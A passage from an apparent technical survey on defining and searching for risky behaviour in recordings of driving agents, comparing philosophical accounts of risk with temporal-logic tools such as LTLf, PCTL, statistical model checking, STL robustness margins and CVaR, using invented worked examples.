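According to O'Sullivan and Mace, Pritchard replies that the objection confuses the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it. Someone with limited evidence can reasonably judge the risk of asbestos to be low and be wrong, as with any other fact. In *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023), Martin Smith argues that the objection survives this reply because, on the modal account, people can reasonably judge the risk of asbestos to be low only if they can already reasonably judge that there is no asbestos. They then don't need the concept of risk to decide whether to drill.

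Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, defends the strange consequence. He treats risk as the opposite of safety, and somebody who gets shot was not safe from being shot. He imagines John, who has lived for more than a month above buried nuclear waste that will kill him. John is at high risk of radiation poisoning whether he knows it or not, and Grossi finds it hard to see how the risk of there being waste in the garden could then be low. He thinks the dice and lottery cases seem absurd only because people judge them by probability, which he regards as a second legitimate notion of risk.

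The asbestos objection matters less for searching recordings than for making decisions, since the person searching can find out which drives ended in a crash. But the modal account would still rank a crash caused by a freak burst tyre on an empty road above clip A. Users can already search for crashes with F crash ("eventually crash"). A search for risky driving should also find clips like A, and should not rank every crash caused by bad luck above them.

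The modal account also needs a measure of distance between worlds, and Hansson says it is far from clear how to define one. In driving, metres or seconds to a collision are obvious candidates, but they measure the distance between cars. Anyone using them for the modal account would have to argue that they also measure how easily a crash could happen.

### Whose information counts

O'Sullivan and Mace extend the asbestos example to two neighbours who are about to drill into their walls and have the same evidence. Only one of the walls contains asbestos. On the modal account the neighbours face different risks, although they have the same reasons to take precautions. On the probabilistic and normic accounts, which depend on evidence, the risks are equal.

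Sometimes, though, people seem to mean a risk that doesn't depend on anyone's evidence. O'Sullivan and Mace say that if an asteroid nobody has noticed is heading for Earth, the risk of an impact is in one sense high. Smith also discusses whether risk is objective or varies with perspective.

In a simulator, the driving agent observes the positions and speeds of the nearest cars, while the program also determines what those cars will do next. If nothing in the program is random, then given its full state and the agent's policy, the probability of a crash in clip A is zero at every step, because no crash follows. A definition based on probability can therefore count clip A as risky only if it leaves out some of that information.

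More evidence doesn't always help the normic account either. Hirvelä and Paterson point out that a stick of dry spaghetti, bent from both ends, breaks into three or more pieces, which puzzled the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone who has broken many sticks knows the next one will do the same, but the result still calls for an explanation. The normic account therefore rates the risk of such a break as low, even though the person knows it will happen.

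Agents can have faults like this. In the second ASQ-IT study, a planted trigger makes the agent start trying to hit other cars. This behaviour certainly calls for an explanation, but that doesn't make it a low risk once the trigger has occurred.

### Combining the accounts

Hirvelä and Paterson propose that the risk of a bad event depends on how many possible worlds contain it and how close those worlds are to the actual one. They give each world a similarity to the actual world, above 0 and at most 1. A world's weight is its similarity divided by the sum of all the similarities, and the risk of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens.

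Their example has five worlds with similarities 1 (the actual world), 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. The table applies the accounts to three invented events.

| Event | Similarity of the worlds where it happens | Share of worlds | Closest world | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 1/5 | 0.7 | 0.7/3 = 0.23 |
| Y | 0.5, 0.1 | 2/5 | 0.5 | 0.6/3 = 0.20 |
| Z | 0.7, 0.7 | 2/5 | 0.7 | 1.4/3 = 0.47 |

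Counting worlds makes Y and Z equally risky, and both riskier than X. The modal account makes X and Z equally risky, and both riskier than Y. The combined theory ranks Z as the riskiest, then X, then Y. Under this theory, risks can add up, and an event can happen without having been at maximal risk. The theory also makes the original lottery bomb riskier than the one with 99 numbers, and riskier than the second bomb provided that neither of those two explodes.

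The combined risks obey the axioms of probability, so the theory might be the probabilistic account with an unusual way of assigning probabilities. Yang, another philosopher, argues that modal accounts of luck ultimately reduce to probability. Hirvelä and Paterson answer that their theory is still modal, because it requires closer worlds to get more weight and closeness is not itself a matter of probability. Applying the theory to traffic would still require finding the similarity numbers, which are given in the example.

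O'Sullivan and Mace argue that people have a concept of risk because it helps them avoid harm when they don't know what will happen, and that different decisions call for different versions of it rather than a single formula. One of their examples is a person with no known heart problems who is thinking of running a marathon. Her death from cardiac arrest would call for a special explanation, so the normic risk is low, and she can tell this without calculating anything. They consider individual decisions like this the core use of the concept.

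A city council planning a marathon, by contrast, needs to know the probability of a death to decide whether to hold the race and how many defibrillators to buy. About one runner in 100,000 dies of cardiac arrest during or just after a marathon, so with 10,000 runners the chance of a death is about 10%. The normic risk that somebody will die is still low, because each runner's death would be abnormal and normic risks don't accumulate across runners. O'Sullivan and Mace reserve the modal notion for cases such as the unseen asteroid and for philosophical questions about how the world is regardless of anyone's evidence.

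The case for putting the normic account at the core depends heavily on how hard it is for an individual to calculate probabilities. A program that can rerun a traffic simulation thousands of times can do this more easily. Someone deciding whether to allow a driving agent on the road is also more like the council than the runner, because the decision covers many trips and people.

### What a query has to fix

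Whichever account a person prefers, they have to make at least six choices before a computer can search for risky behaviour.

- The bad event. The same driving may carry a high risk of hitting another car and a low risk of leaving the road.
- Severity. The query can treat all collisions alike or give more weight to worse ones. Hirvelä and Paterson's theory allows for this by multiplying each world's weight by how bad that world would be and then rescaling.
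- The horizon. Hirvelä notes that people who talk about risk tend to look forward from some moment, and a query has to specify how far. A collision is unlikely in the next minute of driving but much less so over a lifetime.
- The information. A probability is relative to what somebody knows. The modal account needs a similar choice about which initial conditions to hold fixed when comparing worlds.
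- The threshold. The accounts say which of two events is riskier, while a search for "risky" clips needs a yes or a no. Hirvelä says that on the modal account an event is risky if it happens in a world that is "close enough", which leaves the cut-off open.
- The comparison. O'Sullivan and Mace describe a traveller choosing between a nearby river crossing that may have flooded and another three times as far away. The risk at the first matters only in relation to the cost of the second. An agent's behaviour might be risky compared with braking earlier but not compared with how people drive.

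Step 3 of clip A shows how much these choices matter. The gap is 12 metres, and it has just shrunk by 10. Suppose the chance of a collision within the next two steps is 2%, given the positions and speeds the agent observes. A first query counts a clip as risky if this chance is at least 1% at step 3, so clip A matches. Each row of the table changes only one choice. The probabilities and costs are invented.

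| Choice | First query | Changed to | Why clip A no longer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad event | any collision | a collision that injures someone | one collision in ten injures someone, so the chance is 0.2% |
| Severity | ignored | expected damage of at least £100 | a collision costs £2,000, so the expected damage is £40 |
| Horizon | two steps | one step | the gap would have to shrink by 12 m at once, more than in any step of the clip |
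| Information | what the agent observes | the full state of a simulator without randomness | no crash follows, so the chance is 0 |
| Threshold | 1% | 5% | 2% is too low |
| Comparison | none | riskier than a typical human driver | people in the same position would have a 3% chance of a collision |

Similar changes can bring clip B into the results. If its chance of a collision at step 3 is 0.1%, it doesn't match the first query. It would match if the threshold were 0.05%, or if the query asked for driving riskier than staying 50 metres behind the car ahead.

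## Risk as the chance that things go wrong from here

On the probabilistic account, a clip is risky if a crash was likely enough at some moment in it. An LTLf query over ordinary labels can't capture this, and the argument for that has three premises:

1. Whether a clip matches an LTLf formula depends only on the clip's labels.
2. Two clips can have the same labels even though a crash could easily have followed in one and hardly at all in the other.
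3. Whether behaviour is risky depends on what could have followed.

So if the labels carry no information about possible futures, no LTLf formula over them can match all the risky clips and no others.

Clips A and B of the running example support the first two premises, but a predicate for distance was enough to separate them. Better measurements don't always help. Imagine two agents that produce clips identical in every coordinate and action, in which the car brakes when the gap falls to 6 metres. The first agent always brakes in that state. The second brakes seven times out of ten and otherwise accelerates, and its clip shows one of the times it braked. The second agent ran a much greater risk, but this can't be seen in the recording.

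Someone who uses "risky" to mean only "with a gap below 10 metres" can reject the third premise, and for them an LTLf query with a distance predicate is enough. But that query would also return ordinary traffic jams.

A richer predicate would solve the problem. For example, a developer could add one that is true whenever the probability of a crash from the current state is at least 0.2. This doesn't contradict the argument, which only rules out labels that ignore the future. However, such a predicate is harder to compute. A program can work out lane-1 from the coordinates of one state, but a crash probability also depends on how the agent and the traffic around it are likely to behave next, so the program needs a model of both.

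### From one future to a tree of futures

A linear-time logic such as LTLf describes one sequence of states, whereas a branching-time logic evaluates a formula at a state, using the tree of all possible continuations from that state. The simplest branching-time logics can only express whether some continuation, or every continuation, satisfies a condition. This is too crude for traffic, because almost any state on a motorway has some continuation with a crash, and very few lead to a crash in every continuation.

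Hansson and Jonsson added numerical probabilities in 1994 with probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) describes its two kinds of formula. A path formula describes one continuation, using "next", "until" and "until" with a limit of k steps. A state formula is true or false at a state. State formulas include predicates and their combinations with "not" and "and". PCTL adds the state formula P≥p[ψ], which is true if the continuations that satisfy the path formula ψ have a total probability of at least p. The sign can also be >, ≤ or <. For example, P≥0.2[F≤2 crash] means that the probability of a crash within the next two steps is at least 0.2.

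Since P≥p[ψ] is a state formula, it can appear inside another state formula. For example, P≤0.1[F P≥0.2[F≤2 crash]] means that the agent has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a state where a crash within two steps is at least 20% likely.

In PCTL, every temporal operator needs its own P. The extension PCTL* drops this restriction, so a whole temporal formula can go inside the brackets. For example, P>0[F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1)] is true if the agent could at some point reach lane 4 and later return to lane 1.

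### A tight spot

A small invented model shows how the calculation works. The agent's car is close behind another car, in a state called "tight". At each step, one of three things happens.

- With probability 0.1, the car crashes.
- With probability 0.6, it stays in "tight".
- With probability 0.3, the road opens up and the danger is over.

These crash probabilities are much higher than the 2% assumed earlier for clip A, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

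Let x be the probability of ever crashing from "tight". To crash, the car must either do so at once or stay in "tight" and face the same probability x again, so x = 0.1 + 0.6x, which gives x = 0.25. Within two steps, the car can crash at the first step (0.1) or stay and crash at the second (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06), for a total of 0.16. In general, the probability of a crash within k steps is 0.25 × (1 − 0.6ᵏ).

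| Horizon | Probability of a crash | At least 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.100 | no |
| 2 steps | 0.160 | no |
| 3 steps | 0.196 | no |
| 4 steps | 0.218 | yes |
| no limit | 0.250 | yes |

With a threshold of 0.2, "tight" is therefore a risky state if the query covers the whole future, but not if it covers only two steps.

Setting no limit works in the example only because the danger there ends for good. On a real motorway, an open road eventually leads to another tight spot. If the car can get back into "tight" from every state and the drive never ends, the probability of an eventual crash is 1 everywhere, so every clip would count as risky, including clip B.

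The threshold is easier to handle than the horizon. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses queries that return the probability itself, and points out that one such value is enough to check any threshold. A search tool could similarly rank clips by the highest crash probability in each, so that users would see the most dangerous clips first and could decide for themselves where to stop.

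### "Risky" as a computed label

A PCTL formula is true or false at each state, so it can serve as a state predicate. A developer picks a horizon and a threshold, computes the probability of a crash within the horizon for every state in the model, and adds the label "risky" to each recorded state whose probability reaches the threshold. ASQ-IT's search program could then use "risky" just as it uses lane-1, without any changes.

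Suppose steps 3 and 4 of clip A correspond to "tight", the query has no limit on the horizon, and no other step in either clip reaches 0.2. Then only steps 3 and 4 of clip A are labelled "risky". The query F risky ∧ G¬crash ("eventually risky and never a crash") matches only clip A. It finds clips where the agent took a risk and didn't crash, which a search for crashes would miss.

The same label supports other searches.

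| Query | Clips it finds |
|---|---|
| F risky ∧ G¬crash | the agent took a gamble and got away with it |
| F(risky ∧ X risky) | the agent stayed in danger for at least two steps in a row |
| ¬risky U crash | a crash came without warning |

The last query would match the freak burst tyre on an empty road, so a user can separate bad luck from bad driving. This works under the standard reading of "until". Under the stricter reading that Amitai and colleagues give, the query could never match anything, because a crashed car has a crash probability of 1, which makes the crash state itself risky.

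PCTL* can apply the same conditions to the model instead of the recordings, which gives the probability of a lucky escape rather than examples of one. From "tight", the probability of F risky ∧ G¬crash is 0.75, because the state is already risky and the car escapes three times out of four.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses computed labels similarly, though not for risk. The agent chooses drug and fluid doses for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each state, Gross computed which of the patient's 47 measurements most influenced the agent's choice and stored the answer as a label. In 93.4% of states, it was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. A PCTL query showed that the agent was certain to reach such a state eventually. Gross suspects that the agent had learned to continue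 or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

A computed label makes sense only if the state contains everything that affects the future. In the example, the car stays in "tight" with probability 0.6 however long it has been there. If the agent brakes harder after three tight steps in a row, "tight" no longer has a single crash probability. Gross describes the usual remedy of adding the relevant history to the state, which increases the number of states. For example, "tight" becomes "tight for one step", "tight for two steps" and so on.

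### Whose policy the probability describes

The label also assumes a fixed policy, because the probabilities in the example already combine the agent's choices with the behaviour of the traffic. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) shows how to combine them. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the probability of moving from s to s′ under policy π is the sum of π(a | s) × T(s, a, s′) over all actions a. The result is a Markov chain, a model with no choices left.

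Suppose the agent in "tight" brakes half the time and keeps its speed the other half.

| Action in "tight" | Crash | Stay tight | Road opens | Probability of ever crashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always brake | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| always keep speed | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| each half the time | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The probability of a crash from "tight" is therefore 0.04 under the best possible policy, 0.25 under the agent's own policy, and 0.60 under the worst possible policy. With a threshold of 0.2, "tight" is risky for this agent but not for one that always brakes.

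The minimum describes the situation more than the agent. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) calls it the "danger" of a state, and a high value means things are likely to go wrong whatever the agent does. The maximum is useful for proving that a system is safe under any policy, but it would make a poor label for driving clips. The worst policy steers into the nearest car, so almost every state in traffic would count as risky. When searching for an agent's risky behaviour, the natural choice is to use the agent's own policy.

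The notation doesn't always make clear which probability is meant. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, write their safety requirement as P≤λ[F unsafe] and define it as a limit on the maximum probability over all policies. Gross and Spieker use almost the same notation for the probability under one trained policy. Anyone who copies a formula from one paper to another could end up with a different query.

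An example in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (2022) shows how much risk depends on the policy. A robot that turns left when it meets another robot in an aisle has a 0.5 probability of avoiding a crash over the next ten minutes. When an expert changes the policy so that the robot turns right, the probability rises to 0.7. After such a change, a developer has to recompute every "risky" label, even though the aisle is the same.

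### Checking trained agents

To compute these probabilities for a real neural network, Gross and Spieker use a probabilistic model checker called Storm. This kind of program takes a model and a formula and calculates the answer. The model here is a Markov chain, which they build without looking inside the network. They start from the initial state, query the network for its action probabilities, add every state that could come next, and repeat until no new states appear.

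They trained agents on three simple games and compared three ways of building the model. The first keeps only the agent's most likely action in each state, the second keeps every action the agent might take, and the third does not use the agent's policy and gives the highest probability any policy could reach.

| Event | Likeliest action only | Agent's own policy | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chicken gets across a busy road (Freeway) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
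| A climber ever hits a falling object (Crazy Climber) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The agent hits an obstacle in under 100 steps (Avoidance) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

The climber would never collide if it always took its most likely action, but it sometimes picks another, and so it is certain to collide eventually. A developer who simplified the policy this way before checking it would have concluded that a collision was impossible. "Eventually" has no time limit here, though, and the trained agent had earned about 76 points per episode, at one point per level climbed, so it could evidently climb a long way first. A limit like the one in the Avoidance query would have been more informative.

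The more precise check, which used the climber's own policy, took about 22 minutes, while the simplified version took less than two and a half. In all three games the agent's policy could also reach every state in the environment, so following it reduced the number of transitions to check but not the number of states. Larger environments quickly become impossible to check in full. In *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs*, Yang, Raskin and De Raedt (2021) describe a toy world of stackable blocks that has 501 states with five blocks and over 58 million with ten. They reduce the number by reasoning about groups of similar objects together. A similar approach might work for cars in traffic, since it rarely matters which particular car is in front.

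Gross and Spieker's method also requires discrete states and actions. The highway simulator uses continuous coordinates, so a developer would first have to round positions and speeds to a grid. The resulting probabilities would be exact only for the rounded version of the simulator.

Gross's sepsis study applies the same approach to a 717-state model built from about 17,000 patient records. In this model, the highest survival probability any policy can achieve is 0.8751 and the lowest is 0.633. The trained agent achieves 0.8751, so its patients have a 12.5% chance of dying, but no other policy would do better. Without these bounds, one might blame the agent for deaths it couldn't have prevented. The agent's result is less impressive than it looks, because Gross first trained the agent to copy the best policy and then replaced every worse action during further training. The records date from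 2001 to 2012, and Gross warns against using the results to guide treatment.

*COOL-MC* (2026) applies the software behind this study, also called COOL-MC, to the maintenance of a network of bridges, and a companion paper with the same title and year applies it to stocks of blood platelets. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines model checking with an analysis of the neural network itself.

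### Letting people ask about possible futures

In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) let people ask about the future behaviour of a team of trained robots. For example, a user might ask why robots I and II don't first clear an obstacle and then leave robot II to fight a fire by itself. The program turns this sequence of tasks into a PCTL* formula of the form P>0[F(first task ∧ F second task)], which is true if there is any chance that the robots do the tasks in that order.

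To build the model, Boggess and colleagues run the robots many times and record which robot has finished which task. They estimate the probabilities by counting how often one such state follows another. If the model contains the sequence, the answer is yes. If not, the program runs the robots again from the states that came closest to it, favouring those with few samples. If the sequence still doesn't appear, the program explains why, for example that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. In tests with up to nine agents, a positive answer took 0.8 to 24 seconds, and a negative answer with its explanations took 2 seconds to about 2 minutes.

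Eighty-eight people then used the explanations to judge whether a new plan would work. On average, they answered 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly, against 0.6 with an adapted version of an earlier method. But the earlier method explained only the first obstacle in a plan, and some questions required knowing about the second. The study shows that complete explanations help people predict what robots can do. It didn't test whether people can write queries about possible futures, because the researchers had chosen the queries in advance.

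With "> 0", the formula tests only whether a crash is possible, and the answer is nearly always "yes" because almost any driving agent could crash. Replacing 0 with a threshold such as 0.2 turns the formula into a query about risk, but answering it requires accurate probabilities, whereas the original requires only one example of a crash.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), the same researchers' next study, moves further away from probabilities. Its robots act separately and see only their surroundings, so the order of their tasks is often unclear. The study's program answers "when", "why not" and "what" questions by separating conditions that must hold from those that "may" be needed. Twenty-one people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with ones that left out the uncertain conditions.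 But in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the program marked all 153 conditions in its answers as uncertain. Somebody looking for risky behaviour also needs to know how likely each of these conditions is to be needed.

### Replaying a clip with the same luck

A crash probability averages over everything that could happen from a state. A person watching clip A may have a narrower question, such as whether the car would have crashed on this particular drive if the agent hadn't braked. *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes* (Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti, 2025) develops a logic for such questions. Its formulas apply to a recorded trajectory and can express how likely it is that a condition would have held if the agent had switched to another policy some steps earlier, with the same chance events. The logic can express everything PCTL* can, and more.

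Kazemi and colleagues give the example of a robot on a flat surface. Its next position is its current position plus its chosen movement plus a random push. On the recorded run it ends at (1.3, 2.1), inside a forbidden area where the first coordinate is at least 1 and the second at least 2. They recover each push by subtracting the current position and the movement from the next position. They then replay the run with the same pushes and more cautious movements, and the robot ends at (0.9, 1.4), outside the area.

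With continuous positions and a simple equation, only one set of pushes fits the recording. In a model with discrete states, many chance events could have produced the same step, so the answer is again a probability. That probability also depends on an assumption about how chance events would carry over to the alternative run, which we can't check from the recording.

### When nobody has a model

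A developer who has a simulator but no list of its transition probabilities can estimate a crash probability by sampling. For step 4 of clip A, the developer restarts the simulator from that state many times, lets the agent drive, and counts the crashes. The simulator has to vary what the other cars do, or every run will end the same way.

*Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard bound on the error. After N independent runs, the observed share of crashes lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ. For "tight" with a two-step horizon, the true value is 0.16. An error of less than 0.04 is enough to show that it is below 0.2, which takes about 1,150 runs at 95% confidence. With a three-step horizon, the true value is 0.196, so the error must be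 less than 0.004, which takes about 115,000 runs. If the true value were exactly 0.2, no number of runs would be enough to decide, and Wang and colleagues have to assume that this doesn't happen. Ranking clips by their estimated probability avoids this problem because it doesn't require deciding which side of the threshold a borderline clip falls on.

Wang and colleagues designed their method for the harder problem of finding the highest probability that any policy can reach. Their program keeps an upper and a lower bound for each action, tries the action with the highest upper bound, and stops when the bounds show whether the answer is above or below the threshold.

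Ji and Filieri estimate a model from recordings instead. They divide the states into boxes and count how often each action leads from one box to another. A box that contains a known unsafe state counts as unsafe, even if some of its states are harmless, so the errors are on the cautious side. But the program treats every state as safe until the agent reaches an unsafe one. A model built from clips A and B alone would give every state a crash probability of zero, because neither clip contains a crash.

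Sampling a thousand runs for every frame in a large library would take too long. It is faster to train a neural network to predict the crash probability directly from the state. The simplest training data are recorded states, each marked with whether a crash followed within the horizon. The network can also be trained using methods from reinforcement learning. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* notes that the probability of reaching a goal equals the expected total reward if the agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. A standard method for predicting an agent's future reward can therefore predict its crash probability if "crash" is treated as the goal.

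This holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Many reinforcement learning programs multiply rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.8, the value of "tight" is 0.1 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.19, instead of 0.25. A developer who read this number as a probability would wrongly put the state below the 0.2 threshold.

A threshold also means little unless the predictor is calibrated, meaning that a crash follows about 20% of the states it scores 0.2, about 5% of those it scores 0.05, and so on. To check this, the developer groups states from new recordings by predicted probability and compares each group's prediction with its actual crash rate. If crashes follow only 50 of 1,000 states scored 0.2, the actual rate is 5%, and a search for states with a 20% risk returns many that are far safer. The predictor may still rank states correctly, so a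 user who only wants to see the riskiest clips first might not notice the error.

Calibration isn't enough. If crashes follow 2% of all recorded states, a predictor that assigns 0.02 to every state is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish clip A from clip B. A predictor can also be accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare situation, such as the one that triggered the planted fault in the second ASQ-IT study. Serious crashes are rare, so there may be too few to check the high predictions. A thousand frames from one drive that ended in a crash are evidence of only one crash. Retraining the agent changes the probabilities, so the developer has to check the predictor again.

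### Risky policies

People also call a whole policy risky, which is a different kind of claim from calling one clip risky. Suppose a developer claims that the probability of ever crashing from "tight" is at most 0.2. A single clip of a crash can't refute this, because the claim allows for some crashes. Zhou and Li define a counterexample to such a claim as a set of trajectories whose total probability is above the limit. In the example, the car can crash at the first step (0.1), the second (0.06), the third (0.036), the fourth (0.0216) and so on. The first three probabilities add up to 0.196, which is within the limit. Adding the fourth gives 0.2176, so the smallest counterexample has four trajectories.

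In computer science, a hyperproperty is a property of a set of trajectories rather than of a single one. A risk limit is a probabilistic hyperproperty, because it also depends on how likely each trajectory in the set is. A tool that only tests clips one at a time therefore can't establish that a policy is risky.

Zhou and Li show that a set of safe trajectories can come from an unsafe policy. An expert crosses a grid of 64 squares, some of them unsafe, and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps, yet none of the 10,000 demonstrations does so. This would practically never happen in a random sample, so the demonstrations must have been selected, and Zhou and Li remark that human experts tend to show only their successes. An agent that learned from these demonstrations had an 82.6% chance of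 entering an unsafe square. Every demonstration would pass a search for unsafe squares, and a bound based on the number of clean episodes would put the expert's failure rate at no more than 0.03%, when it is actually 24.6%.

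## Risk as closeness to failure, and how bad the worst cases are

Estimating a crash probability takes a model of the traffic or many simulator runs. It is easier to measure how close a car came to crashing, because the distances are already in the recording. In clip A of the running example, the gap to the car ahead fell to 6 metres, while in clip B it never fell below 24 metres. Engineers who test cars and robots have a standard way to turn such distances into a score for a whole temporal formula. The score ranks clips by how narrowly they avoided failure, and the scores from many drives show how bad an agent's worst drives are.

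### Signal temporal logic and its margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic for measured quantities. Its predicates compare a number with a threshold, as in gap > 5, and its operators can have time limits. For example, F[0,2] φ means that φ is true at some point in the next two seconds, or two steps if time is discrete.

An STL formula is true or false of a trajectory, but it also has a margin, which most papers call its robustness. The margin of a formula at step i comes from the margins of its parts:

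- The margin of gap > 5 is gap − 5, and the margin of gap < 10 is 10 − gap.
- The margin of ¬φ is the margin of φ with its sign reversed.
- The margin of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the two margins, and that of φ ∨ ψ is the larger.
- The margin of G φ is the smallest margin of φ from step i onwards, and that of F φ is the largest.
- For φ U ψ, take each step k at which ψ could come true, and find the smallest value among ψ's margin at k and φ's margins before k. The margin is the largest of these values.

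"Always" amounts to joining the conditions at every moment with "and", so the score of the whole clip is the score at its worst moment. The table shows the calculation for G(gap > 5), which means "the gap always exceeds 5 metres".

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Margin of the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A, gap − 5 | 25 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Clip B, gap − 5 | 25 | 23 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 19 |

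A clip with a positive margin satisfies the formula, and one with a negative margin violates it. A margin of zero doesn't determine which. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that the margin has several definitions and that this one, built from maximum and minimum, is the most common in testing. *RTAMT* (2025), which presents a program for computing margins, describes the margin as roughly how much the clip would have to change to alter whether it satisfies the formula. If a sensor measures every gap in clip A to within half a metre, the true gaps also stayed above 5 metres.

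The margin can understate this distance. The formula "gap > 5 or gap < 6" is true for every gap, yet at 5.5 metres its margin is only 0.5. If each predicate's margin is the distance to its threshold, the margin never overstates how far a clip that satisfies a formula is from violating it. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this property.

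### Near misses

A near miss is a clip with a small positive margin. If "small" means at most 2 metres, clip A is a near miss for G(gap > 5) and clip B is not. As with crash probabilities, a search tool can sort the clips instead of using a 2-metre cutoff. If the formula contains only one threshold, sorting also removes the need to decide how many metres count as "close", because replacing 5 metres with 4 adds 1 to every clip's margin and leaves the order unchanged.

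Computing a margin doesn't require a model of the traffic, so it works on any recording with the right measurements. The drawback is that two agents with identical clips get identical margins, even if their policies differ.

The margin resembles the modal account, on which a crash is riskier the less would have to change for it to happen. Both depend only on the nearest case of failure, so they share the weakness that small risks don't add up. A car with 1 metre to spare from one hazard has the same margin as a car with 1 metre to spare from each of ten, because the margin is the smallest of the distances.

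But distance between recordings differs from distance between possible worlds. Clip A would break the 5-metre rule if the gap at step 4 were a little over a metre smaller and the other gaps stayed the same, but the calculation doesn't check whether real cars could move that way. Conversely, a child on the pavement may almost run into the road after a ball. Very little would have had to change for a collision, but no gap in the recording looks small if the recording leaves out pedestrians on the pavement. The two approaches also differ once the bad event has happened. On the modal account, every actual event was at maximal risk, whereas a margin of −4 means a worse breach than a margin of −1.

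### Where the margin misleads

A gap of 6 metres in a traffic jam gives G(gap > 5) a margin of 1, the same as in clip A, although neither car in the jam can close the gap quickly. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) corrects for this by replacing a predicate's distance from its threshold with a forecast. A program samples many manoeuvres that the car could physically make from the current state. At each step up to a horizon, it finds the share of these futures in which the predicate keeps its present truth value. It then averages the shares over the steps and rescales the result to between 0 and 1 if the predicate is true now, or between −1 and 0 if it is false.

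Suppose the predicate is gap > 5, the gap is 6 metres, and the horizon is two steps. If the car is closing fast, the predicate might hold in 100% of the futures now, 60% after one step and 40% after two, for an average of 0.67. In the traffic jam, the shares might be 100%, 100% and 97%, for an average of 0.99. These figures are invented, but they show how the average can differ between two situations with the same ordinary margin.

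Lin and colleagues sample the possible manoeuvres evenly instead of following the agent's policy, so their number still measures how much room the car has rather than how likely the agent is to crash. Calculating it also requires a model of how cars move, which the ordinary margin doesn't need.

The margin for "always" doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts. Because it is the minimum over all steps, a clip with one step at 6 metres has the same margin as a clip that stays at 6 metres throughout. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for the total time that a condition holds. If φ must hold for at least τ steps, the margin is the τ-th largest margin of φ. For "the gap exceeds 10 metres in at least four of the five steps", the margins in clip A are 20, 12, 2, −4 and 10. The fourth largest is 2, so clip A passes despite the step at 6 metres. A clip that stays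 at 6 metres has a margin of −4 at every step, so it fails.

A trajectory can be close to failure in time without being close in distance. For example, a car may cross a junction half a second before a lorry and never come within ten metres of it. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses a time margin, which reflects how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares a table of such measures, including some that combine how long a violation lasts with how severe it is.

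Formulas that mix units also cause trouble. Suppose a rule requires a distance gap of more than 5 metres and a time gap of more than 1 second, and two clips satisfy it as follows.

| | Distance to spare | Time to spare | Margin with time in seconds | Margin with time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 8 m | 0.5 s | 0.5 | 8 |
| Clip 2 | 1 m | 0.9 s | 0.9 | 1 |

Clip 1 is the nearer miss when time is measured in seconds, but switching to milliseconds makes clip 2 the nearer miss, even though the driving is the same. The margin's sign doesn't change, so the choice of units doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether clips satisfy the rule. But a ranking by margin is meaningless until someone puts the quantities on a common scale.

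Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, convert every margin to time. They divide distances by a ship's maximum speed, angles by its maximum turning rate, and differences in speed by its maximum acceleration. For a ship with a maximum speed of 15 metres per second, 900 metres becomes 60 seconds. Each margin then approximates the time the ships would need, at worst, to reverse the predicate's truth value. This scale is sensible for collisions, but a different one could change which clips come first.

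### From one clip to many

A margin describes one drive, so to compare agents we need to summarise the margins of many drives. The choice of summary can decide which agent looks riskier. Over ten drives, agent C's margins for G(gap > 5) are 19, 15, 12, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 1 and −2. Agent D's margin is 5 every time.

Papers on risk usually work with a cost, for which higher is worse, so the cost here is the margin with its sign reversed. The expected value is the average cost. The value at risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest cost that at least a share β of outcomes do not exceed. At β = 0.8, it marks where the worst fifth of drives begins. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within that worst fifth. For a random cost Z, its general definition is

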